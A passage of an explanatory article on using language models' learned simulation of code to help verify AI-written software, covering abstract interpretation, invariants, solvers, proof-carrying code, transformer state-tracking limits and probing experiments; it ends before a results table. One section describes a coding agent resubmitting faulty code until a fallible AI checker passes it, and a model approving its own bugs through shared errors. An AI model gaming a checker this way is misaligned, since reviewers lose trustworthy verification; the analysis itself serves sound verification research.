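# Can learned internal simulations of code support verification of AI-written software?

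## Program verification and learned simulation: the background

Program verification is the field concerned with proving that a program does what it should on every input it could receive. Language models, the systems behind AI coding tools, learn from large quantities of text and code to predict what comes next, and some of them also learn to track or predict what a program does when it runs. *Learned simulation* refers to this ability. It is fallible, so a model that predicts a thousand runs correctly may still get the next one wrong. The question of whether it can nonetheless help verify programs, particularly those written by AI, involves two fields with very different standards of evidence.

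The question is already practical. As of May 2026, the AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) reports that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out, nobody has measured the share across the industry.

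Human code review has not kept pace with the volume of new code. At Meta, the number of significant lines in a change merged by a human rose 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) conclude that a workflow in which humans read most changes "does not scale". For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they would like, while 19% said less often. Asked about subtly incorrect code, 40% said more often and 26% said less often. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that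 solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

An obvious remedy is to have AI review the code too, as many organisations already do. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Such review catches real bugs but also misses many. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Changes that pass through Meta's automated reviewer are reverted a third as often as other changes, but Meta sends it the changes that already look safe, and that selection alone would lower the rate.

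### Runs, specifications and soundness

A *program state* consists of the values of all variables and the position in the code at one moment of execution. An *execution trace* is the sequence of program states that one run passes through. A *specification* states precisely what the program must do, so that a person or tool can check the program against it.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that testing examines only a subset of the possible runs, so it can miss errors in the others. The alternative is to examine a superset, which includes every possible run and perhaps some impossible ones. If no run in the superset contains an error, no possible run does either.

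An analysis is *sound* if it never declares a property to hold when some run violates it. Examining a superset of the program's possible runs makes an analysis sound but can cause *false alarms*, which are warnings about errors that occur only in the impossible runs. *Abstract Interpretation* (Urban, 2025) illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85, for a total of $75.60, and rounding each price up to the next ten dollars gives $90. The rounded total correctly assures a shopper with $100 that the money is enough, but it gives a false alarm to a shopper with $80, who could also pay the actual bill. More careful rounding would remove this false alarm, but no automatic sound method can remove them all, because the general problem is undecidable (no algorithm solves every case).

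When a sound verification tool reports no error, the program has no errors of the kind the tool checks for, but a possible error it reports may be a false alarm. A language model asked the same question can both raise false alarms and miss real errors.

### One program, three methods

The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, for any n ≥ 0.

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
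    s = s + i
return s
```

The program's specification requires the returned s to equal n(n+1)/2. For n = 3, the pair (i, s) starts at (0, 0) and becomes (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 6) after successive passes through the loop. The result is correct, since 3·4/2 = 6. A tester could run the program for every n up to 1,000 and find no errors, but it could still fail at n = 1,001, and an author could deliberately hide a special case above the tested range.

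**Abstract interpretation** runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, so that the result covers every real run. The simplest description is an interval, a lowest and a highest possible value for each variable. Each time the analysis comes back to the top of the loop it widens its intervals just enough to include the new values along with the old:

| Arrival at the top of the loop | Real run with n = 3 | Interval for i | Interval for s |
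|---|---|---|---|
| First | i = 0, s = 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Second | i = 1, s = 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Third | i = 2, s = 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 3] |
| Fourth | i = 3, s = 6 | [0, 3] | [0, 6] |
| After widening | | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |

Since n could be any number, the upper bounds would climb forever. When a bound keeps moving, the analysis therefore replaces it with infinity, a deliberate overestimate called *widening*. One more pass through the loop confirms that [0, ∞) is stable for both variables, since adding non-negative numbers yields non-negative numbers. The analysis then stops, having proved that s ≥ 0 for every n.

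The interval analysis has not proved the formula, and running it longer would not help, because an interval bounds a variable by constants and the specification relates s to n. Intervals cannot even show that i never exceeds n, because n is unknown; *The Octagon Abstract Domain* makes this point about a similar loop. Polyhedra can express i ≤ n and s ≥ i because they record linear inequalities among several variables, though their memory use in practice grows exponentially with the number of variables. But no set of linear inequalities can make s equal i(i+1)/2 for every i, because that expression is quadratic.

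Static analysis by abstract interpretation sometimes fails to find a description that would prove a property, even when it can express one. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, gives the example of an index i that counts up to 42 and then returns to 0. The analysis computes [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and widens to [0, ∞), which is too coarse to prove that i stays below 1,000. If the analysis had guessed the interval [0, 42], it would have proved this immediately. Surprisingly, the proof also succeeds if the analysis begins with less information, knowing only that i starts somewhere between 0 and 42. A good guess from an outside source can therefore help even a tool that can do the logical reasoning itself.

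**Symbolic execution** runs a program on unknowns instead of actual inputs and collects the conditions under which the program takes each path. If the input is an unknown N ≥ 0, execution forks at the first test of the loop condition, 0 < N. On the branch where the condition is false, N = 0 and the program returns 0. On the other branch, N is at least 1, the loop body sets i = 1 and s = 1, and execution forks again at the next test, 1 < N. The path that exits the loop there has the condition N = 1 and returns 1. The path that exits one iteration later has the condition N = 2 and returns 3.

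Every path satisfies the specification, but there is one path for each value of n, so the procedure never finishes unless somebody sets a bound. A bound of ten passes covers only n = 0 to n = 10. This program is hard for symbolic execution because the length of its loop depends on the input. In code that branches on whether an amount exceeds a limit, two paths may cover billions of inputs, and symbolic execution does far better than testing. Bounded model checking, a close relative, has the same limitation as symbolic execution with a bound. It explores only the beginnings of runs and misses later errors, so Cousot does not call it proof.

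**Proof from a loop invariant** avoids counting passes altogether. A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. For the summation program, the statement

s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n

does the job, and three checks confirm it.

1. *It holds at the start.* With i = 0 and s = 0, the first part reads 0 = 0·1/2, and 0 ≤ n because the program accepts only n ≥ 0.
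2. *Each pass preserves it.* Suppose it holds and the loop runs again, so that i < n. The new i is i + 1, which is at most n because both are whole numbers. The new s is i(i+1)/2 + (i+1), which equals (i+1)(i+2)/2, and that is the invariant again with i + 1 in place of i.
3. *It gives the result at exit.* The loop stops when i < n is false, so i ≥ n. Together with i ≤ n this forces i = n, and s = i(i+1)/2 becomes s = n(n+1)/2.

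Monniaux states the same three conditions for programs in general. S describes the starting states, I is the invariant, τ relates a state x to the state x′ one step later, and C is the property to prove. The conditions are that, for all x and x′, S(x) ⇒ I(x); I(x) ∧ τ(x, x′) ⇒ I(x′); and I(x) ⇒ C(x).

The checks are routine algebra. The hard part was finding the invariant, and both halves of it matter. Without "i ≤ n", the first two checks still succeed but the third fails, because i > n is no longer ruled out. A statement can also be true of every real run and still fail the second check. For example, "s ≥ 0" is always true in real runs, but the second check covers every state that fits the statement, including i = −5 with s = 0, which no real run reaches. One pass from that state gives i = −4 and s = −4, so the check fails. Adding "i ≥ 0" repairs the proof, and the interval analysis found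 exactly these two facts.

### Solvers, proof checkers and what remains to trust

People rarely do these checks by hand. An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* is a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. To prove that one statement implies another, a verification tool uses the solver to search for a counterexample. For the second check, the solver looks for whole numbers i, s and n such that s = i(i+1)/2 and i < n, but the invariant fails after one more pass. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such numbers exist and the check has succeeded for all values.

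Suppose the guess were s = i² instead. It holds at the start (0 = 0) and after the first pass (1 = 1). The solver would return the counterexample i = 1 and s = 1, from which the next pass produces i = 2 and s = 3, where the guess requires s = 4. The solver may also return "unknown" or run out of time, because formulas that multiply unknowns together, as these do, are hard in general.

A *proof checker* reads a finished proof and confirms mechanically that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Unlike an SMT solver, it does not search. For the summation program, the proof would be an induction, with the algebra of the second check spelled out. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq run the final check in a small core program, the kernel, so mistakes elsewhere in the system cannot let a false proof through. An SMT solver is much larger and uses many shortcuts, and a bug in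 any of them could produce a wrong "unsatisfiable". Some solvers reduce that risk by writing out a proof of their answer for a separate checker to confirm.

An invariant or a written proof is an example of a *certificate*, an object that lets a checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever made it, which makes certificates attractive for AI. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) calls this approach generate-and-check and describes it as the dominant way of using language models in verification. The model proposes an invariant or a proof step, an external verifier accepts or rejects it, and the argument for correctness does not depend on the model. The paper adds that this works only where a verifier can formally validate the model's contribution. A solver cannot check, for instance, whether a third-party library respects an undocumented convention.

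Even after the checker accepts a proof, people must still trust the checker itself, the specification, the translation from code into formulas, the compiler that turns the source into machine code, the libraries that the program calls, and the hardware. A specification can be too weak. If this one had required only s ≥ 0, a program consisting of the line "return 0" would have passed. A translation can also be inaccurate. The proof above treats i and s as mathematical whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. For n = 65,536 the true sum is 2,147,516,416, so in a language with such integers the program fails even though the algebra is correct. A faithful translation would have modelled the limit, and the second check would have failed. When AI writes the specification as well as the code, the specification is probably the weakest of these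 points, because no checker can determine whether it states what people wanted.

### Hidden states, probes and AUC

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It computes each prediction in layers, often dozens of them. The *hidden state* is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer for a given token. Training shapes these numbers to help prediction, and nobody assigns them a meaning. If a model keeps track of s as it reads the summation program, its hidden states must encode the value of s somewhere, in a form that people can't read directly.

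A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) used probes to study a language model that wrote short programs to steer a robot around a grid. After each token, they recorded the model's hidden states, averaged over the layers into a list of 1,024 numbers, and executed the program so far to find the robot's position and direction. They trained probes to predict the position and direction from the numbers alone, then tested the probes on programs written for a new set of tasks.

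A high score shows that a probe can extract the information from the model's hidden states, but not that the model computed it. The hidden states might contain little more than a record of the program's text, from which a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to execute the program. Jin and Rinard measured a combined accuracy of 63.2% with the simplest kind of probe and 82.3% with a small two-layer network on the same hidden states. Since the model was identical in both cases, a probe's score needs a control before it can be used to conclude much about the model. Even a controlled score doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

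Accuracy can also mislead when most programs in a collection are correct. If 95% are, a classifier that labels everything "correct" is 95% accurate but finds no bugs. Many studies therefore report the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three buggy programs get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The buggy program scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

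A probe with a high AUC can still be far from sound. For example, if 100 of 10,000 code changes are buggy, a probe with an AUC of about 0.96 would, at a plausible alarm threshold, catch 90 of the bugs and also flag 990 of the 9,900 good changes. Reviewers would find one real bug in every twelve alarms, which may well be a good use of their time. But the probe would miss the other ten bugs, while a sound analysis would miss none.

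### Three meanings of "simulation"

Researchers use the word "simulation" for at least three things. Internal learned simulation is information about program states that a probe can read in a model's hidden states. Explicit simulation is a trace that the model writes out line by line. The third is a correct final answer about what a program returns, which is only an outcome that a model might reach through either kind of simulation or neither.

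A model asked what the summation program returns for n = 100 can produce the well-known answer, 5050, from memory or from the formula, without following the loop. If the loop is changed to skip the addition when i = 37, the right answer becomes 5013, but a model that relied on the formula will still give 5050. A benchmark made up of familiar programs cannot distinguish a model that follows the code from one that recalls the answer or applies a formula.

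A written trace can also contain errors when the final answer is right, or be almost entirely correct when the answer is wrong. A model may write that s is 11 when i reaches 4 (it should be 10) and still finish with 5050 because it recognised the problem. Or it may trace 99 passes correctly and get the last one wrong. Even a flawless trace requires little of the hidden states, because each line follows from the one before. After the line i = 4 and s = 10, for example, the next is i = 5 and s = 15. A model that can add two small numbers and copy the result could write the whole trace without representing what the loop will eventually compute.

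Readable hidden states do not guarantee either of the other two. A probe might recover s = 15 at a point where the model goes on to write 14, because the later layers did not use the value.

These differences determine what a checker can use for verification. Anyone can check a written trace or a final answer by running the program, but even a perfect trace for n = 100 establishes only the outcome of a single test. A probe's reading of the hidden states is a statistical estimate, which cannot serve as a step in a proof. The invariant s = i(i+1)/2 covers every n, and a solver can check it regardless of where it came from. In principle, a model could be good at following runs and poor at finding invariants, or the reverse.

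## What theory says a fallible predictor can add to a proof

Any sound tool that always finishes must sometimes answer "unknown" because of Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. A semantic property depends on what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever divides by zero, rather than on its text, such as whether it contains an if-statement. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

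No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it meets the summation program's specification, which is to return n(n+1)/2 for every n. Suppose one could. Take any program P with an input x, and build a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The new program is correct if P halts on x and incorrect if P runs forever, because then it never returns anything. The algorithm could therefore be used to decide whether P halts on x, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) lists other verification tasks that fall under Rice's theorem, including memory safety and the equivalence of two programs.

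Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* illustrates the "unknown" answer with a program that computes 1/(X+1−Y), which fails only when Y = X+1. If an analysis keeps a separate range for each variable, those ranges will often include such a pair even if no real run produces one, and the analysis then has to answer "unknown". An analysis that tracks remainders may do better. For instance, if X and Y are always even, X+1−Y is odd and can't be zero. But there will be other programs for which that analysis also has to answer "unknown".

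A language model is an algorithm, so Rice's theorem applies to it however much it is trained. If it answers "yes" or "no" every time, some of its answers will be wrong. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. A tool can still prove a particular program correct, and a correct guess from the model can let it do so where it would otherwise have answered "unknown".

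### Hard to find, easy to check

Checking a proof always finishes, because a proof has finitely many lines, but searching for one may not. A program could generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one. It would eventually find a proof if one existed, and would otherwise search forever. Even short proofs take a lot of computation to find this way. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion candidate proofs of ten steps, while checking any one of them takes ten steps.

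Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, built a security mechanism on this difference. It lets a host, such as an operating system, run fast machine code from an untrusted producer. The host publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what the code may do. The producer sends the code with its loop invariants and a proof that the code obeys the policy. The host itself then derives, from the code and the invariants, the logical formula that must hold for the code to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes it. Because the host derives the formula from the code it is about to run, a producer can't cheat by attaching a valid proof of some other program.

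Checking a proof takes little code and little time. Necula estimates that a simple version of the checker takes only a couple of pages of code. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) applied the method to network packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Validating the proofs took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once, after which the filters ran without any safety checks. Generating the proofs was the main practical difficulty, and Necula attributes much of it to the need for sufficiently strong loop invariants.

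If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails. If it succeeds, the resulting code still obeys the policy. The same argument applies when the producer is a language model. But a safety policy can be as incomplete as any other specification. One of Necula's examples is an assembly routine that adds up the integers in a list. Its policy covers only data types and memory access, so it does not require the sum to be right.

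A claim that a program is faulty can also have a certificate. The simplest is an input that makes the program fail, which anyone can check by running the program on it. A certificate that a program never stops must give a finite description of an infinite run. Sultan and colleagues found that models often correctly claim that a program never stops without producing a description that a checker accepts.

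### Proposer, guide and replacement

A learned simulation can play three roles in verification. As a *proposer*, it suggests a certificate and a sound tool checks it. The tool rejects a wrong suggestion, such as s = i² for the summation program, after one solver call. If a model finds a usable invariant in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will need twenty attempts on average, which take forty seconds to check at two seconds each.

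As a *guide*, the model chooses the order in which a sound tool searches. If symbolic execution has 100 paths to explore and the model predicts a bug on the 37th, the tool can start there. Mitchell and Wang describe uses of this kind, in which the model makes only decisions that don't affect soundness. If the prediction is wrong, the tool finds the bug later than it might have. But the model must leave every path on the list. If it deletes 60 paths because it predicts that no input can reach them, and it is wrong about one, the tool will miss any bug on that path.

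A model is a *replacement* if it carries out a step of the analysis itself and nothing checks the result. The step may be as small as predicting the range of s after a loop or as large as the entire verdict. Either way, an error can lead the analysis to pass a faulty program. A replacement is therefore dangerous even if it is right 95% of the time, whereas a proposer can be useful even if it is right only 5% of the time, because its output is checked.

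Errors by a proposer or a guide only slow verification, but they can slow it enough that the tool reaches its time limit. The tool must then return "unknown", and users who choose to merge the code anyway lose the benefit of soundness.

Replacing a sound tool with a fallible analysis is especially risky when an AI agent revises and resubmits code until it passes. A sound tool rejects every faulty program, however many the agent submits. Suppose instead that the analysis passes 10% of faulty programs and the agent submits ten faulty versions. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because resubmitting until something passes selects for the analysis's mistakes.

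### What a sound step requires

Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, state the condition that every step of an abstract interpretation must meet. Let z be an abstract description, such as an interval, and let γ(z) be the set of all real values that fit it. Let F be the real effect of a program statement and F♯ the analyser's version of it. The step is sound if

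F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F♯(z)) for every z.

In words, the analyser's result must cover everything that the statement could really produce from any value that fits the description.

If x lies in the interval [−2, 3], the statement y = x·x gives y the interval [0, 9], because x may be 0. A faulty rule that squares only the two endpoints gives [4, 9]. If the next statement computes 100/y, an analysis using that rule will classify the division as safe, but the program crashes when x = 0.

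The endpoint rule gives the right interval whenever x cannot change sign. If 99% of the intervals in a test set lie on one side of zero, the rule scores at least 99%, but it is still unsound. A rule that always answers "anything from −∞ to ∞" is sound, though it would score close to zero on the same test. Accuracy is an average over a set of cases, while the condition above must hold for every z, including untested ones. Testing more cases doesn't remove this difference. If 3,000 random cases produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the step fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of that kind, but the next program may contain mostly cases of another kind.

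One way to let a model do the work of a step and keep the guarantee is to have a solver check each result. Gu and colleagues go further and check the rule itself, once, for all possible inputs. In their system, a language model proposes the rule as a short piece of code instead of carrying out the step itself. A tool built on an SMT solver then either proves the rule sound or returns a counterexample. If the rule is unsound, the system measures how far it is from sound and feeds that score, with the counterexample, into the next attempt. The system found a sound rule for HardSigmoid, for which the literature had none in the abstract domain they used. Their application is the verification of neural networks, which they consider easier than analysing ordinary programs because a network's variables have known bounds.

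A third option is to ignore the intermediate steps and check only the end result. If a model guesses the interval [0, 42] for a loop index, as in Monniaux's example, a sound tool can check it like any other loop invariant, even if every step of the model's reasoning was wrong.

### How errors build up

Small error rates per step compound over a long run when nothing checks the steps. If a model predicts each step with 99.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance that it predicts 1,000 steps correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The summation program with n = 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 steps (a loop test and two assignments per pass), so the chance of predicting its whole run correctly is about 5%. To predict a 1,000-step run correctly 99% of the time, the model would need about 99.999% accuracy per step.

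A chain of sound steps, by contrast, stays sound at any length. If the first result covers every real state, and the second covers everything that can follow from the first, then the second covers every real state too, and so on. The results may grow broader and cause more false alarms. Checking each step also makes a fallible predictor usable. If a solver tests each of 1,000 abstract steps and the model retries after a failure, a model with 99.9% accuracy needs about one retry in the entire analysis.

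The 37% figure depends heavily on errors being independent across steps. Without independence, an average error rate of 0.1% per step could leave anywhere from 0% to 99.9% of 1,000-step runs flawless. The share is 0% if every run contains exactly one error, and 99.9% if all the errors fall in one run out of every thousand, with that run wrong at every step.

Real errors cluster. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, tested CWM, Meta's open model trained to predict the program state after each executed statement. On fifteen simple string functions, CWM predicted the result of a single call correctly 95.3% of the time on average. If errors were independent, it would have been right about 79% of the time on five nested calls, but it was right 25% of the time. On seventy equally deep compositions that used other types of data, it made no mistakes. Rahmani attributes the string errors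 to the way each operation can change how characters group into tokens, which makes the output of one call an awkward input for the next.

A wrong command in a written trace can also corrupt every state after it, as Rahmani observed in a permutation-tracking test. This doesn't lower the 37%, because the calculation already counts a run as failed at its first error, but the later states are no longer even approximately right. Sometimes the program overwrites the wrong value before using it, and the error disappears.

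### What a transformer can track

A model might avoid the long chain of written steps by keeping track of the program state internally as it reads. In theory, *transformers*, the architecture behind most language models, can do this only to a limited extent, because they have a fixed number of layers and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer program has more tokens, but the model has no more layers in which to work through them in sequence.

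*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a list of five items and a sequence of swaps, such as `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]`. Working out where an item ends up after any number of swaps requires composing permutations of five objects. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input. Composing these permutations is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that the two classes differ. If they do, no such transformer of fixed depth can follow swap sequences of every length or evaluate code in general. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives examples of code in which even predicting the next token requires this kind of tracking.

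The theorem concerns arbitrarily long inputs, so a sufficiently deep transformer can still handle any given length. Many programs are also easier than a shell game. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer can look back over its entire input, so it can often retrieve a value it hasn't tracked. If a program sets x = 4 and never changes it, the model only needs to find that line, whereas after a series of swaps no single line contains the answer.

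*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels, based on how a program updates its variables, and tests Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| How the program changes a variable | Example | Recent models on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it once | `let x = 4` | Strong |
| Overwrites it with a new value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Strong |
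| Updates it from its own value | `x = x + 5` | Chance level somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| Swaps it with another variable | `x, y = y, x` | Chance level in the same range |

The complexity argument rules out only the last level. The same paper proves that an idealised transformer can express the third, so the failures there must have another cause, such as training. The paper also measures how often changing a variable partway through a run could alter the final output. This sensitivity tends to be high at the two hard levels. Short Python functions from a standard benchmark split into a group with very high sensitivity and a group with very low sensitivity, so ordinary code probably contains plenty of both easy and hard code.

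These limits restrict what probes can read. If a model cannot compute a long program's state in a single pass, its hidden states cannot reliably contain that state, and a small probe cannot read it from them. Some architectures escape the limit by adding recurrent layers, which carry a state forward from token to token, but Merrill and colleagues showed that several popular recurrent designs have the same weakness as transformers.

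Writing out intermediate steps also relaxes the limit, because each written token becomes input for the next pass through the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight at best. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a slightly generalised transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, and so can track the five swapped items. With a polynomial number of steps, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

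Writing out a program's steps takes fewer tokens than it first appeared. Earlier constructions simulated the program through a Turing machine, which must move along a tape to reach a memory cell, so t instructions could take on the order of t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows how several kinds of idealised transformer can simulate the program directly. In the simplest kind, the number of tokens per instruction grows with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time, or with the square of that logarithm if the program multiplies or divides. Ignoring constant factors, a million instructions would take 20 million to 400 million tokens, compared with a trillion under the older method.

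These results all concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. Writing out every step avoids the depth limit on internal simulation, but errors can then build up again over millions of steps.

### Why not simply run the program?

A processor correctly executes a million instructions in about a millisecond. If a program is complete, its input is known, and its effects are harmless, running it takes less compute than predicting its behavior and is more reliable. Prediction can therefore help only when running the program is impossible or insufficient.

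Unbounded inputs are the most obvious of these, since nobody can run the summation program for every n. But a model that simulates one run at a time can't cover every n either. An invariant would help, and real runs provide good clues for guessing one. The states (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 6) suggest s = i(i+1)/2 to a person or a model, whether a processor or a prediction produced them. Unbounded inputs are therefore a reason to want models that generalise well from runs.

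The case for prediction is stronger when part of the environment is missing. Mitchell and Wang give an invented example in which a program passes a payment request to a third-party parser and then to a third-party signature checker, and the analyser doesn't have the source code for either. A sound tool would have to assume that these components might return anything, which leads to false alarms. A model can read the documentation and predict what they return, but no solver can confirm the prediction. Mitchell and Wang propose a scale of trust that ranks a model's judgement lowest when there is no evidence that others can inspect, and ranks a finding highest when a tool, an inspection of the source code or a human audit has validated it.

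Even an unconfirmed prediction can contribute to a proof if the program tests it. Necula notes that a producer can insert run-time checks to make code easier to certify. If a model predicts that the parser always returns a positive amount, the program can check the amount after every call and stop if it isn't positive. The proof can then rely on the check instead of the prediction. A wrong prediction would halt some legitimate payments but never let a negative amount through.

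Some code is unsafe to run as a test because it deletes records or moves money. A sandbox with simulated services removes most of the danger, but the results are only as good as the simulated services. A model can help choose which runs to try there. When an agent is halfway through writing a function, there may be nothing to run yet, but a probe on the agent's hidden states might flag a likely mistake early. In both cases the model acts as a guide, and the real checks come later.

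### When the writer and the simulator share a mistake

The other objection is that when a model simulates code it wrote, it may repeat the mistake that caused a bug. In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1. Suppose a model writes a program to add up the numbers from 1 to n, but uses `range(1, n)` as if it included n. For n = 3, the program returns 1 + 2 = 3. If the model repeats the mistake in its simulation, it predicts 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which matches the specification, and approves the program.

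The damage depends on how often a model's mistakes in writing code coincide with its mistakes in simulating it. Suppose 10% of the model's programs have bugs, and its simulation misses 10% of bugs. If the failures are independent, 1% of all programs are faulty and still pass. If half of the bugs instead come from misunderstandings that the simulation shares, it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 5.5% of programs are faulty and pass. Coding agents that review their own work risk sharing errors in this way.

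Asking the same model several times may not help much. Three independent judges that are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority 97% of the time, but three samples that share a misreading are no better than one. Some of the errors that Rahmani found look systematic. The separator "-." is a single token by itself, but that token doesn't appear when the model reads "a-.-.b", and the model then splits the string incorrectly. It would probably misjudge the same string again, and it uses the same tokens when it writes code. A model from another developer should share fewer errors, though perhaps still too many to count as independent if both models learned from much the same public code.

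The objection is much weaker against a proposer. The model that is wrong about `range` would suggest an invariant that fits its mistaken prediction of what its loop does. The solver works from what the loop actually does, so it would reject the invariant, and the rejection may lead someone to the bug. A guide with the same error would rate the loop as unlikely to contain a bug and send the tool there last, which would delay the discovery.

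A misunderstanding of the request is harder to catch. If the user wanted to add up only the even numbers, but the model wrote both the program and the specification to add up all the numbers, the program is wrong even though its proof is valid.

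## Experiments on small models trained from scratch

Theory can establish limits on what a transformer could track, but only experiments can show whether ordinary training on text produces a model that tracks program states at all. Small models trained from scratch allow the cleanest tests because the experimenters generate all the training text and so know exactly what it contains.

Jin and Rinard kept intermediate program states out of their training data. Their programs control Karel, a robot from a teaching language of the same name, on an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers. The robot can move forward one square, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. The researchers removed the language's loops and conditionals, so each program is a plain list of commands. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training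 text consisted of the five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by the program. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next token of these texts.

For the test, the model received 10,000 new sets of grid pairs and wrote a program for each. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. During the first half of training, about 10% were correct and many were highly repetitive. At one point the model wrote nine `pickMarker` commands in a row regardless of the grids. Over the next quarter the programs became far more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter it climbed to 92.4%. Jin and Rinard call the three phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. By the end, the model's programs were on average shorter than those it had trained on, so it was doing more than imitating typical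 training programs.

### What the probes recovered

The probes used the hidden states to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was directly ahead. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. The "current" state is the state after the command the model is about to write, so even this score involves a little prediction.

| Method | Current state | One command later | Two commands later |
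|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Baseline: assume the true current state never changes | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The baseline does well because many commands leave most of the features unchanged. No probe beats it one command ahead, and only the two-layer network beats it two commands ahead, by 1.7 points. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model encodes what it will write before writing it. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, which starts from the true current state, while the probes must first recover that state, but a 1.7-point lead is still weak evidence for planning.

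Probe scores also rose with the share of correct programs during the second half of training (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that improve steadily during training will correlate.

Every training program had at least six commands, so the training texts never showed a state that one to five commands had produced. The two-layer probe still got the direction right 87% to 89% of the time at those depths, which suggests that the model had not simply memorised states from the texts. The probe's accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one command to 74.9% after five and 62.9% after eight, which fits a simulation that accumulates errors. The model probably also recalls some states, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% to 59.9% at six commands, the shortest program length in the training set.

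### Changing what the commands mean

Jin and Rinard designed a control to tell whether the model tracks the robot or the probe learns to execute the commands itself:

1. They kept the model's programs and the recorded hidden states exactly as they were.
2. They gave the commands new meanings. In the "flip" version, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` trade places. In the "adversarial" version, `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` turns it left, `turnLeft` turns it right, and the two marker commands also become turns.
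3. They ran every program again from the same starting grids under the new meanings, which gave a new set of states.
4. They trained a new probe to predict the new states from the old hidden states, and compared its score with the original probe's.

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `turnRight`, `move`, `move`. Normally the robot ends two squares to the east, facing east. Under the flip meanings it ends two squares to the west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings it ends one square to the north, facing south.

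If the hidden states held only a list of commands, a probe should learn one set of meanings about as easily as another. If they held the robot's real position, the new probe would have to work out the altered position from the real one, and should do worse. These are the scores for the current state:

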